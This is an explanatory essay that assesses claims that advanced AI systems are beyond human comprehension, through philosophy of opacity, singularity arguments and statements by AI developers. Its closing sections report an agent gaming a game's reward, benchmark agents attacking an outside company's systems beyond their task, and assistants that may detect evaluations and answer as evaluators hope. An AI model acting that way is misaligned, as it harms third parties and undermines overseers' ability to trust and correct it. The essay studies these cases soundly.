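# Claims that AI systems are minds beyond human comprehension, and how to assess them

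## What it means for a mind to be beyond human comprehension

Researchers, company executives and commentators have claimed that the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are already beyond human understanding, or soon will be. Some add that this has not been true of any earlier technology. The claim is based on two different arguments. One is that any intelligence far greater than ours must be incomprehensible to us. The other is that the companies building present systems no longer know how those systems work. Critics reply that both arguments exaggerate how hard such systems are to understand.

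Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which has several senses. A person can understand a system in one sense but not in another. The word "mind" matters less, because whether an AI system is conscious makes little difference to whether people can understand it. The same questions arise about a weather simulation, which nobody considers a mind.

### How people make a language model

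A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers design the architecture, which specifies what numbers the program multiplies and adds, and in what order. A large model contains billions of these numbers, known as parameters or weights, and engineers do not choose most of them by hand.

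Training sets them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the model a passage from an enormous collection of text and compares the model's prediction with the fragment that actually came next. A formula called the loss turns the error into a single number. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment, so that a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. A procedure called backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus, then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The program adjusts every weight accordingly:

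new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

It repeats this over a vast amount of text. Companies then train the model further on answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests, again by adjusting its weights.

This training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training of a network, which students in a first course often program themselves, from the trained network, whose behaviour depends on more factors than anyone can survey. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik attributes the difference to how much developers decide. They choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training material, but they do not normally choose the values of the weights, so they only partly determine how the system solves its problem. No programmer wrote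 the rule by which a model rhymes or spots a bug, which is why some people in the field describe such systems as "grown, not made".

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that a neural network is in one sense fully transparent, because it is a mathematical expression that anyone with the weights, including its developers, can write out. But people lack an explanation of what the parts of that expression do and how they combine. Examining the weights one at a time would probably not provide one, since, as Zednik notes, many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights.

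### Four senses of comprehension

Someone who claims to understand a system may mean any of the following:

1. She knows the mechanism, that is, what the working parts are and how they turn an input into an output.
2. She can predict the system's behaviour.
3. She can follow the ideas in the output well enough to see why a plan or a proof works, and perhaps to use the same ideas herself.
4. She can check that the output is right, whether or not she could have produced it.

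An imaginary chess engine shows how these can occur separately. Suppose a programmer who is a decent club player writes one by hand. Her program lists the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula she chose, which gives points for features such as a rook or a sheltered king, and plays the move with the best worst-case score. She knows the mechanism completely and could explain it on a whiteboard.

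A chess player facing a much stronger engine cannot predict its moves. If the engine examines 50 million positions a second and takes a minute over each move, it examines three billion positions per move. At one a second, without sleep, she would need about 95 years to go through them. More generally, if she could reliably name the engine's next move, she could play as well as it does by making those moves herself. Yet she can predict with great confidence that it will beat her. Writers on AI use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unable to predict a smarter agent's particular actions while being able to predict that it will reach its goal. So "predicting behaviour" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether they mean the moves or the result.

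After losing, she plays through the game again. Some of the engine's moves embody ideas she knows from books. A small pawn advance on move 19 baffles her until move 34, when the pawn turns out to guard the one square her king needed. Another move never makes sense to her at all. She follows the ideas in part. Checking the result, on the other hand, takes a few seconds, because checkmate is there on the board for anyone who knows the rules. (Checking that the pawn advance was the *best* move available would be much harder, and she would probably want a second engine for it. How easy an output is to check depends on exactly what one claims for it.)

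Now suppose she replaces her scoring formula with a neural network trained on millions of games. She still knows the search procedure, the architecture and the training method, but she can no longer explain why one position scores higher than another. As before, she cannot predict the moves, expects to lose, follows some of the ideas and recognises checkmate. Unpredictable moves are therefore poor evidence that a system has an unknowable mechanism, since the handwritten program produced them too. People can also predict behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it. They anticipate what friends and dogs will do fairly well with no knowledge of neuroscience.

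### Opaque to whom

A system is usually called opaque when someone does not know how it works. Zednik stresses that a system is opaque only to a particular agent, never in itself. He borrows an example from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, a program that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. The bank teller has to know what to type into each field and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the program has to know about the variables between input and output, which the teller can ignore. A regulator checking for discrimination has different questions, and so does the applicant. The same program can be clear enough for one of these people and useless to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which deals with opacity in astrophysics, calls opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users.

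People who claim that AI systems are beyond human comprehension often switch between meaning that a layperson, an individual expert or a whole community of experts with instruments cannot understand them. Most laypeople could not explain a refrigerator, and large scientific projects divide the work so that no single participant understands all of it. The claim is therefore interesting only if it means that specialists could not explain the system even by pooling what they know and using the best tools they have.

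### In practice and in principle

The most influential definitions of opacity come from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), who was writing about simulations in physics and chemistry well before language models. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at *t*. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X ever to know all of those elements at once.

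Essential opacity need not be permanent, so the definition offers at best weak support for the strongest claims about AI, though a reader could easily take "essential" to mean "for ever". Humphreys explains that simulations run so fast and involve so many steps that no person or group can in practice reproduce them, and he devotes a section to the need for philosophers of science to consider what is possible in practice. Zednik accordingly takes the impossibility to be practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power, and concludes that better techniques of analysis can reduce what is impossible to know. The handwritten chess engine arguably qualifies as essentially opaque, because its author will never inspect three billion positions, but few people would call it an incomprehensible mind.

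Whether the engine qualifies as opaque depends on what counts as a "relevant element". In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Claus Beisbart argues that the definition fails whether the elements are large or small. If they are large (for the chess engine, "search the moves", "score the positions", "pick the best"), a person can know them all and the process is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), try to repair the definition by treating a computation as a long justification, which is opaque when a person cannot survey all of its steps. Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this way but thinks the account is too narrow, because checking every step is not the same as understanding why the outcome arises. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it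 difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This notion seems more useful for AI because it lets us ask how much a new tool has reduced a system's opacity, while Humphreys's definition only classifies a system as opaque or not.

A system is incomprehensible *in practice* if people have not yet understood it with present tools, and *in principle* if humans could not understand it however long they tried and whatever tools they used. Statements about current models mostly support only the claim that they are incomprehensible in practice. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on an academic blog, notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out understanding those steps afterwards through patient analysis.

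Humphreys later raised the stronger possibility. In a 2017 paper quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he and Ramón Alvarado ask whether some representations that match no familiar linguistic concept are "permanently unknowable". Repeated failure to interpret a network could not settle this, because a later attempt might succeed. Showing that some representations are permanently unknowable would require an argument about the limits of human minds, such as the philosopher Colin McGinn's idea of cognitive closure, on which a given kind of mind may be permanently unable to form the concepts it would need.

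### What a paradigm shift would require

People who hold that AI breaks with all earlier technology sometimes call the break a paradigm shift. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn popularised the phrase with his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He argued that most research is "normal science", which is puzzle-solving by people who share theories, instruments, values and a stock of model solutions. He used "paradigm" both for this whole package and, more narrowly, for the model solutions. In his account, scientists at first ignore results that do not fit or explain them away. If serious anomalies pile up, scientists lose confidence in their paradigm, and in the crisis that follows they may replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* emphasises that such revolutions differ in kind from normal science and are more than periods of faster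 progress. The new theory may also fail to explain something that the old one seemed to explain.

Kuhn called the scientific traditions before and after a revolution *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. They differ partly in their problems and standards. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract one another, but once the theory was accepted, physicists stopped regarding that as a legitimate question. The traditions also differ in their concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the sun but not the earth for followers of Ptolemy, and the earth but not the sun for followers of Copernicus. Kuhn also held, more controversially, that scientists on either side see different things when they look at the same object,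 so that a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw constrained fall.

Concepts can be incommensurable with ours and still be comprehensible. Kuhn denied that incommensurability ruled out even comparison, and he came upon the idea by coming to understand passages of Aristotle's physics. He had found them absurd as a graduate student in the 1940s, but they made sense once he saw that Aristotle's "motion" covers growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place. Anyone who cites Kuhn to argue that machine concepts are permanently alien has to explain why people could not learn them in the same way.

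Whether AI could cause paradigm shifts in science is a separate question from whether human concepts fit AI. *The Denario project* (2025), a paper on AI agents for research, suggests that language models could catalyze a shift because they challenge the central place of individual human thought in discovery. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) would test an AI for that role by giving it everything scientists knew up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. The test is demanding because that discovery took a conceptual revolution, not just a better prediction. Passing it would make the system a great scientist but not an incomprehensible one, since physics students learn relativity every year.

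Evidence that AI has already changed scientific practice on this scale is thin. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Of the 14,484 English words tracked, 796 surged after 2022, but most trends in vocabulary, topics and paper structure continued with few detectable breaks. However, the study measured how scientists write, and journal articles could easily keep the same format even if what their readers understand had changed.

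Ignorance alone, however great, does not establish a shift. Another essay on the same blog, Crooked Timber (2026), points out that people have long lived with processes whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not, including much of what happens in their own brains. Humphreys dates the computational version of such processes to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran certain simulations on electronic computers. A model with a trillion weights instead of a billion has more numbers that people cannot interpret, which is a difference in quantity.

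To meet Kuhn's criteria, a claimant would have to identify an anomaly by showing that methods that explained earlier machines, such as reading the code or testing the parts separately, fail on AI systems and keep failing as the tools improve. The claimant would also have to show that people had changed their concepts or standards in response. Humphreys's paper may describe the best candidate for such a change. He argues that computational methods "push humans away from the centre" of the search for knowledge, whereas earlier accounts of science, including Kuhn's, assumed a community of human scientists. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that philosophers could once treat discovery and understanding as a single human practice, but that machines may separate the two. If the members of a field began to routinely accept results that none of them could follow, on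 the grounds that the results had passed a check, their standards would have changed in Kuhn's sense, even if they knew every mechanism inside the machine. A weather service that replaces its simulation with an unreadable neural network, but still judges forecasts by the same error measures, has not changed its standards in this way.

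## The argument that a much greater intelligence must be incomprehensible

The claim that people could never understand a much greater intelligence is older than language models, and its defenders argue mostly from the nature of intelligence, not from tests on particular machines. Their most secure argument is only that people could not predict such a mind's actions. They also argue that people could not know how it works or follow its ideas, but these stronger claims are much easier to dispute.

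### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference website Arbital, quotes his account of an unwritten sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. Vinge once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that he could not write this story and neither could anyone else.

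Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this difficulty into a claim about history. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". His argument is roughly this:

1. People will create minds more intelligent than their own.
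2. Those minds will create still more intelligent ones, and will do so faster each time.
3. People forecast the future using models of a world in which humans make the important decisions.
4. Such minds will differ from us as much as we differ from animals, so we cannot model their decisions.
5. Therefore human forecasts will fail once such minds drive events.

Vinge took the second step from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Vinge was less sure of the first step. He thought the singularity might never come if brains had far more computing power than most researchers assumed, or if the philosophical critics of machine intelligence were right.

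The argument relies mainly on the comparison with animals, and Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would follow the singularity. To make the comparison more precise, he distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly* superhuman mind thinks as a person does, only faster, so people could follow its thinking if they had enough time. A *strongly* superhuman mind differs from ours in some deeper way, which he found hard to specify. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. If not, speed alone does not explain the gap between dogs and people, and a similar gap might separate people from a greater intelligence. Much of the later disagreement is about whether strongly superhuman minds are possible.

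Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only about predicting behaviour on the scale of civilisations. It leaves open whether engineers could understand how such a mind works or check its answers. Vinge himself made some predictions about the period after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

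Other writers thought people could predict quite a lot. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who mostly sides with Vinge, quotes several of them in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). By his account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would let us exclude some futures. Both predicted results, not the steps that would lead to them.

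### Predicting a better player

The club player's chess engine has already illustrated the argument about prediction. Arbital applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. In full, it runs:

1. Deep Blue plays better chess than a certain woman.
2. Suppose that she could name Deep Blue's next move in every position.
3. Then she could play any game by making the moves she expected from Deep Blue.
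4. She would play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the first step.
5. Therefore she cannot name its next move in every position.

This is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes think. She may still guess most of the moves, such as obvious recaptures, and lose because of the others. Yampolskiy gives the same proof for superintelligence in general and grants that people could predict its decisions better than chance. The proof also assumes that she has no help. If she ran a copy of Deep Blue on a laptop, she could name every move and would play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital adds that the argument can fail in very simple, closed domains. For example, any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can play better than that. As with the handwritten engine, Deep Blue's programmers also knew how it worked.

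She can still predict that she will lose because she knows that Deep Blue chooses moves that lead to winning. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves in that position. On any single turn, she expects the same thing from both opponents, yet she expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. She can forecast the result even though she could not predict Deep Blue's exact moves without calculating as well as it does.

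If RandomBlue makes a move that she thought unlikely, it is probably a bad one drawn by lottery, so she expects to win sooner. But when such a move comes from Deep Blue, the program has probably found something she missed, and she should think less of her chances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who developed the idea of Vingean uncertainty, contrasted this second kind of surprise with noise. In a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

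Forecasting the result this way requires knowing the goal. This is easy with a chess program because, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out, it will not generally do anything except play chess. A general-purpose system learns many tasks, and its makers may have specified its goal only vaguely. Yampolskiy gives the example of "make the world better", and adds that most routes to any desirable state are undesirable or unsafe. A person may be unable to predict such a system's actions because it is more intelligent than she is, or the outcome because she is unsure of its goal. This is perhaps the most worrying use of the argument, because it applies even to a system whose mechanism people know completely.

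because it applies even to a system whose mechanism people know completely.

Some writers make a bolder claim, which they call strong cognitive uncontainability, that an agent could win with options that people could not have invented and, in a phrase Yampolskiy quotes, "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them". One argument for it is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, even though both groups were human. But a child born in the tenth century and brought up in the twentieth could presumably have learned to build a radio. So while the example is good evidence that people fail to anticipate ideas, it is rather poor evidence that they cannot learn them.

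### Accurate explanations and short ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy moves from predicting decisions to explaining them. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". His main argument is a trade-off:

1. A fully accurate explanation of a decision includes everything that contributed to it.
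2. In a large neural network, billions of weights contribute.
3. An explanation that lists them all is just a copy of the network, which nobody can grasp.
4. An explanation short enough to grasp leaves some of them out, so it is not fully accurate.
5. Therefore some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and graspable.

His example is a network that approves or refuses loans on the basis of a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation of a decision could list all hundred facts with their weights, or name only the one or two most important. Some invented numbers show how the short version can mislead. Suppose the system adds up points and approves any total above zero. An applicant's salary adds 12 points and her savings add 9, but each of the other 98 facts subtracts a quarter of a point. Her total is 21 − 24.5 = −3.5, so the bank refuses her, even though the two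 most important facts both count in her favour.

But the bank could give her a better short explanation, such as "Your salary and savings helped, but many small weaknesses outweighed them" or "We would have approved you if your salary had earned four more points". Both statements are accurate, though incomplete. Yampolskiy's definition treats incomplete explanations as inaccurate. By that standard, nobody can explain why a bridge collapsed, since every piece of steel contributed something. A real network's decisions are harder to explain because its inputs interact instead of simply adding up. A short, true answer to the applicant's question may be hard to find or may not exist, but the trade-off does not establish that there is never one.

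He supports the trade-off with a result about compression. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* binary digits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. If explaining a decision means compressing the model and data behind it, some decisions will have no explanation shorter than the original. The mathematics is right, and most strings can't be compressed substantially. But most strings are random, unlike the things people have managed to explain. For example, a few laws and starting positions can generate a long table of planetary positions. Training also makes a network's weights depend on regularities in its data. Counting strings therefore cannot show how far a particular network's decisions would compress.

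Yampolskiy has a separate argument about following an explanation once someone provides it:

1. Every idea requires some minimum intelligence to understand.
2. A superintelligence will use ideas whose minimum is higher than any human's intelligence.
3. Therefore no human will understand those ideas, even from an accurate explanation.

He compares the situation to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and hears about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proposal to measure an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it, separately from the time and memory it uses. He suggests a barrier at an IQ of 250, because nobody has tested that high. Such a barrier would put the ideas in a system's output beyond us, but the second premise assumes most of what he needs to show. An IQ score ranks people against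 one another and does not show which ideas someone could learn with more time, as the five-year-old could learn about DNA by fifteen.

### What Rice's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also appeals to limits from the theory of computation, chiefly a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as eventually printing "hello". Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

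The proof uses an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that print "hello". To find out whether some program *P* stops, she could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and prints "hello" if and only if *P* stops. She could then run the detector on the new program. This would work for every *P*, which Turing showed is impossible, so no perfect detector can exist.

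Because Rice's theorem concerns "arbitrary" programs, it rules out only a single method that works on every program. It does not show that any particular program is beyond analysis, and programmers do prove things about particular programs. We can tell what a one-line program that prints "hello" does without having a general method. A given set of mathematical axioms may be unable to settle the behaviour of some individual programs, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a given AI system is one of them.

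Many questions about a language model also fall outside the theorem because they involve a finite number of cases. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and someone wants to know which fragment it ranks first after every possible prompt of ten fragments. There are about 10^47 such prompts, and each calculation ends after a fixed number of operations, so in principle she could run them all. At a billion prompts a second this would take roughly 3 × 10^30 years, so the obstacle is the size of the task rather than Rice's theorem. An agent that runs indefinitely with unlimited memory is closer to the programs Rice had in mind.

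The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, and it limits any algorithm, whether a superintelligence's or ours. It therefore cannot explain why AI in particular would be incomprehensible to humans in particular. It does rule out a universal test for safe behaviour, which limits prediction and checking, but this limit has applied to every general-purpose computer ever built.

Yampolskiy's use of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem has a similar weakness. He treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation because some true conjectures have no proof. But if a program has made a decision, the record of its calculation proves that it made that decision. The claim that the decision was *correct* might still lack a proof, so the argument shows at most a limit on checking decisions, not on understanding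 how the program makes them.

### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. A mind is likewise closed to any theory it could never understand. A monkey, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real and there is nothing supernatural about them.

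McGinn was writing about consciousness, not AI. He argued as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could form a concept of that property only by introspection, or by observing the brain and inferring what explains their observations.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how those depend on the brain.
4. Observation reveals things laid out in space, and explaining those never requires mentioning consciousness or whatever produces it.
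5. Therefore human minds are closed to the property.

To apply this to AI, someone would have to name a concept that a machine uses and show that no human way of forming concepts could reach it. McGinn does not provide such a case. He also separates closure from intelligence. In a footnote he remarks that even a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants with consciousness if they still formed concepts in the same way. By the same reasoning, a machine could be far more intelligent than people without having any concepts closed to them. To have such concepts, it would need to be a different kind of mind. McGinn thinks that most closure is relative to the kind of mind, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to us, and he leaves open whether any mind could solve the problem of consciousness.

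Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand": being able to produce a true theory of something, and finding that theory intuitive. They think McGinn's arguments bear only on the second. They point to quantum mechanics, where physicists can accurately calculate the behaviour of particles without being able to picture a particle in two places at once. Similarly, people might develop a correct theory of an AI's mechanism that never feels intuitive to anyone. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn has not shown that some things are beyond human understanding; they do not claim to have shown that humans can understand everything.

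If a machine did use concepts we could not understand, we could not follow the ideas that depended on them, and we might not be able to fully describe how the machine works. We could still predict and check some results, just as a monkey with no concept of an electron can see whether a lamp is on.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that there could be strongly superhuman minds of the kind Vinge imagined. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. His argument is roughly this:

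1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can perform any computation that another computer can, given enough memory and time.
3. A person with pencil and paper can do what a universal computer does.
4. The ability to create explanations is likewise all-or-nothing, and people have it.
5. Tools can supply the memory and speed that people lack.
6. Therefore no mind can understand something that people could not in principle understand too.

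Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people make progress by proposing explanations and then criticising them, as The Deep Dish's *Book review* explains. In another review of the book, Fourmilab says that people could in principle explain everything, either by persisting with this process or by building tools such as scientific instruments and computers. Christian Transhumanism's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, the notes to a podcast interview, concludes that there is "no categorical difference" between people and a superintelligent machine.

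This is a good answer to one of Yampolskiy's arguments, in which he compares people to finite automata, very simple machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine cannot check whether the brackets in a formula match if they can be nested to any depth, because deep enough nesting exceeds its memory. With an unlimited supply of paper and suitable rules for using it, it could do so. Turing's model of a universal computer is a machine with finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape. Yampolskiy concedes the point when he writes that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if in theory, "given infinite time", people belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence.

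On Deutsch's view, speeding up a dog's mind gains nothing because a dog never creates explanations, whereas people have already crossed the only threshold there is. Critics such as the science journalist John Horgan find this too convenient. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Horgan sides with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch likens that suggestion to believing in magic. Horgan replies that we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works rather than because it makes sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry use quantum mechanics to support the opposite conclusion, and their argument seems stronger, since people can at least do the calculations and a chimpanzee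 cannot. Still, this one success does not show that there is no further threshold.

The weakest step is probably the move from computing to understanding. Suppose a woman with enough paper and a long enough life carried out a superintelligence's program by hand. She would know every operation and could eventually work out every action, but she might have no idea why any of it made sense, just as someone can follow the rules for long division without knowing why they work. Universality does not by itself enable her to follow the ideas. Deutsch needs his further claim that explaining is all-or-nothing to reach that conclusion, and that claim is a conjecture about human minds rather than a theorem about computers.

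In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 podcast conversation with Sam Harris, Deutsch called the growth of human knowledge "profoundly unpredictable". He would presumably expect any AI that created new knowledge to be unpredictable in the same way.

### How long understanding would take

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, they may not have enough time to do it. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. If a machine had the same advantage over us, one person would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to retrace one day of its reasoning. A thousand people who divided the work perfectly would need 2.7 years. This machine is only weakly superhuman, and a person with enough time might be able to follow all of its reasoning.

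How much Deutsch's tools would help depends on what they do. A computer that stores notes and repeats calculations leaves the understanding to the person, but one that does the reasoning and gives her a summary brings back Yampolskiy's trade-off, because she then has to rely on what the summary leaves out. Harris raised a modest version of this problem when he said that life is too short to check everyone's work. Deutsch agreed that people depend on others, and said he trusts a process of error correction similar to the one he would use himself if he had the time. That is a reasonable way to rely on a doctor or an airline, but it means people accept a result as checked without being able to follow it.

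The calculation above exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because people rarely retrace a discovery to understand it. A student can learn in a year some mathematics that took generations to develop, because she skips the failed attempts and starts with the best notation. If a machine's conclusions have short explanations, people might learn in an afternoon what took it the equivalent of centuries to find. But a fast machine would keep working while they studied. If it produced new ideas faster than people could learn them, people could understand any one of its ideas and still fall further behind.

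## The case that AI developers no longer understand what they build

The arguments about superintelligence concern machines that nobody has built yet. Another argument that AI is incomprehensible concerns the language models that companies already sell, and it comes largely from people who helped build them. Their statements contain four claims that are easy to confuse but can be accepted or rejected separately: developers do not know how the models work, they cannot predict what the models will do, their understanding is falling further behind what the models can do, and the models are a new kind of being.

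### What the builders say they do not know

The claim about the mechanism has the best support. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made it in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The interviewer objected that people designed these systems and so must know how they work. Hinton replied that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution, and that nobody understands exactly how the resulting networks do what they do. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, likewise said in a May 2023 talk quoted by VentureBeat that "we did not build the thing", only a process that builds it.

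Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the fullest version in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares training a model to growing a plant, and writes that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most 3% of them.

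Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research on how models work internally, said at the Vatican in May 2026 that AI models remain in important ways mysterious "even to those of us who train them". He contrasted them with aeroplanes, which he said people understand because they designed every part and know the physics that acts on it (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, 2026).

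These people claim that present models are opaque in practice to the specialists who make them, which is a much stronger claim than that they are opaque to the public. They do not claim that the specialists understand nothing. Hinton told CBS that researchers have a very good idea of *roughly* what a network is doing but lose track when it gets really complicated. They also do not say that humans could never know the mechanism.

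Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, who works on policy rather than research, puts more weight on unpredictability. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley, he called current AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One of his examples dates from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. A program learning to play a boat-racing video game found a barrel that gave it points. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in endless circles to keep hitting the barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model that a company trains to be helpful.

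The boat shows that developers can fail to predict what a system will do, but its behaviour was easy to explain afterwards. Training rewarded points and the boat got them from the barrel, so anyone who watched the recording could see what had gone wrong. Developers can also predict some things about models. Clark himself says that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, "delivered on their promise". A company can therefore be fairly confident that a bigger model will be better overall without knowing what new behaviours it will have. Clark was struck by signs of "situational awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. The model sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool, which he compared to a hammer coming off a factory line and remarking that it is a hammer.

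The word "creature" suggests something more than unpredictability, and Clark says in the speech that he is sure the thing is "coming to life". But his preamble to the published text says that his argument does not depend on whether a model is really self-aware or only acting like a person. He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside it that people can neither fully explain nor fully predict. Olah goes a little further and reports internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, but says he does not know what this means. His report is a reason for more research, but it adds little to the case that AI is incomprehensible, because people could still understand the mechanism of a system that has something like fear.

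### Three trends that could widen the gap

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that AI capabilities were emerging faster than understanding of the principles behind them. In June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a *Science* editorial that this gap could keep growing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes three trends that worry them.

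One argument that developers no longer understand what they build is that AI systems increasingly design, refine and assess other AI systems. Horvitz and West call the result *operational opacity*, in which people can see the outcomes but find it harder to explain what produced them. This would remove some of the knowledge that Hinton says people still have. If an AI system chose the architecture, the data and the learning algorithm, people might understand neither the network nor how it was made. Clark said in 2025 that models were already writing non-trivial parts of the tools and training systems for their successors, though he did not think they were yet improving themselves.

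The next trend is the growth of societies of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and communicate with one another. Horvitz and West fear that such agents could gradually drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. Their behaviour would remain coherent to one another but become harder for people to interpret, which Horvitz and West call *interactional opacity*. An incident in July 2026 illustrates part of the problem. OpenAI agents assigned to solve a coding benchmark instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* reports that there was so much evidence that the outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the agents behind the attack had not invented a private language, and the investigators could read what individual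 agents had written. One had noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it too.

Horvitz and West also expect long-running AI assistants to build detailed models of the people who use them, including their fears and their need to belong. Assistants would be no harder to understand mechanically, but they would learn more about their users while the users learned little about them. The assistants' behaviour could also become less informative, because an assistant that can detect an evaluation and predict what the evaluator hopes to see might give the expected answer instead of revealing how it reasons.

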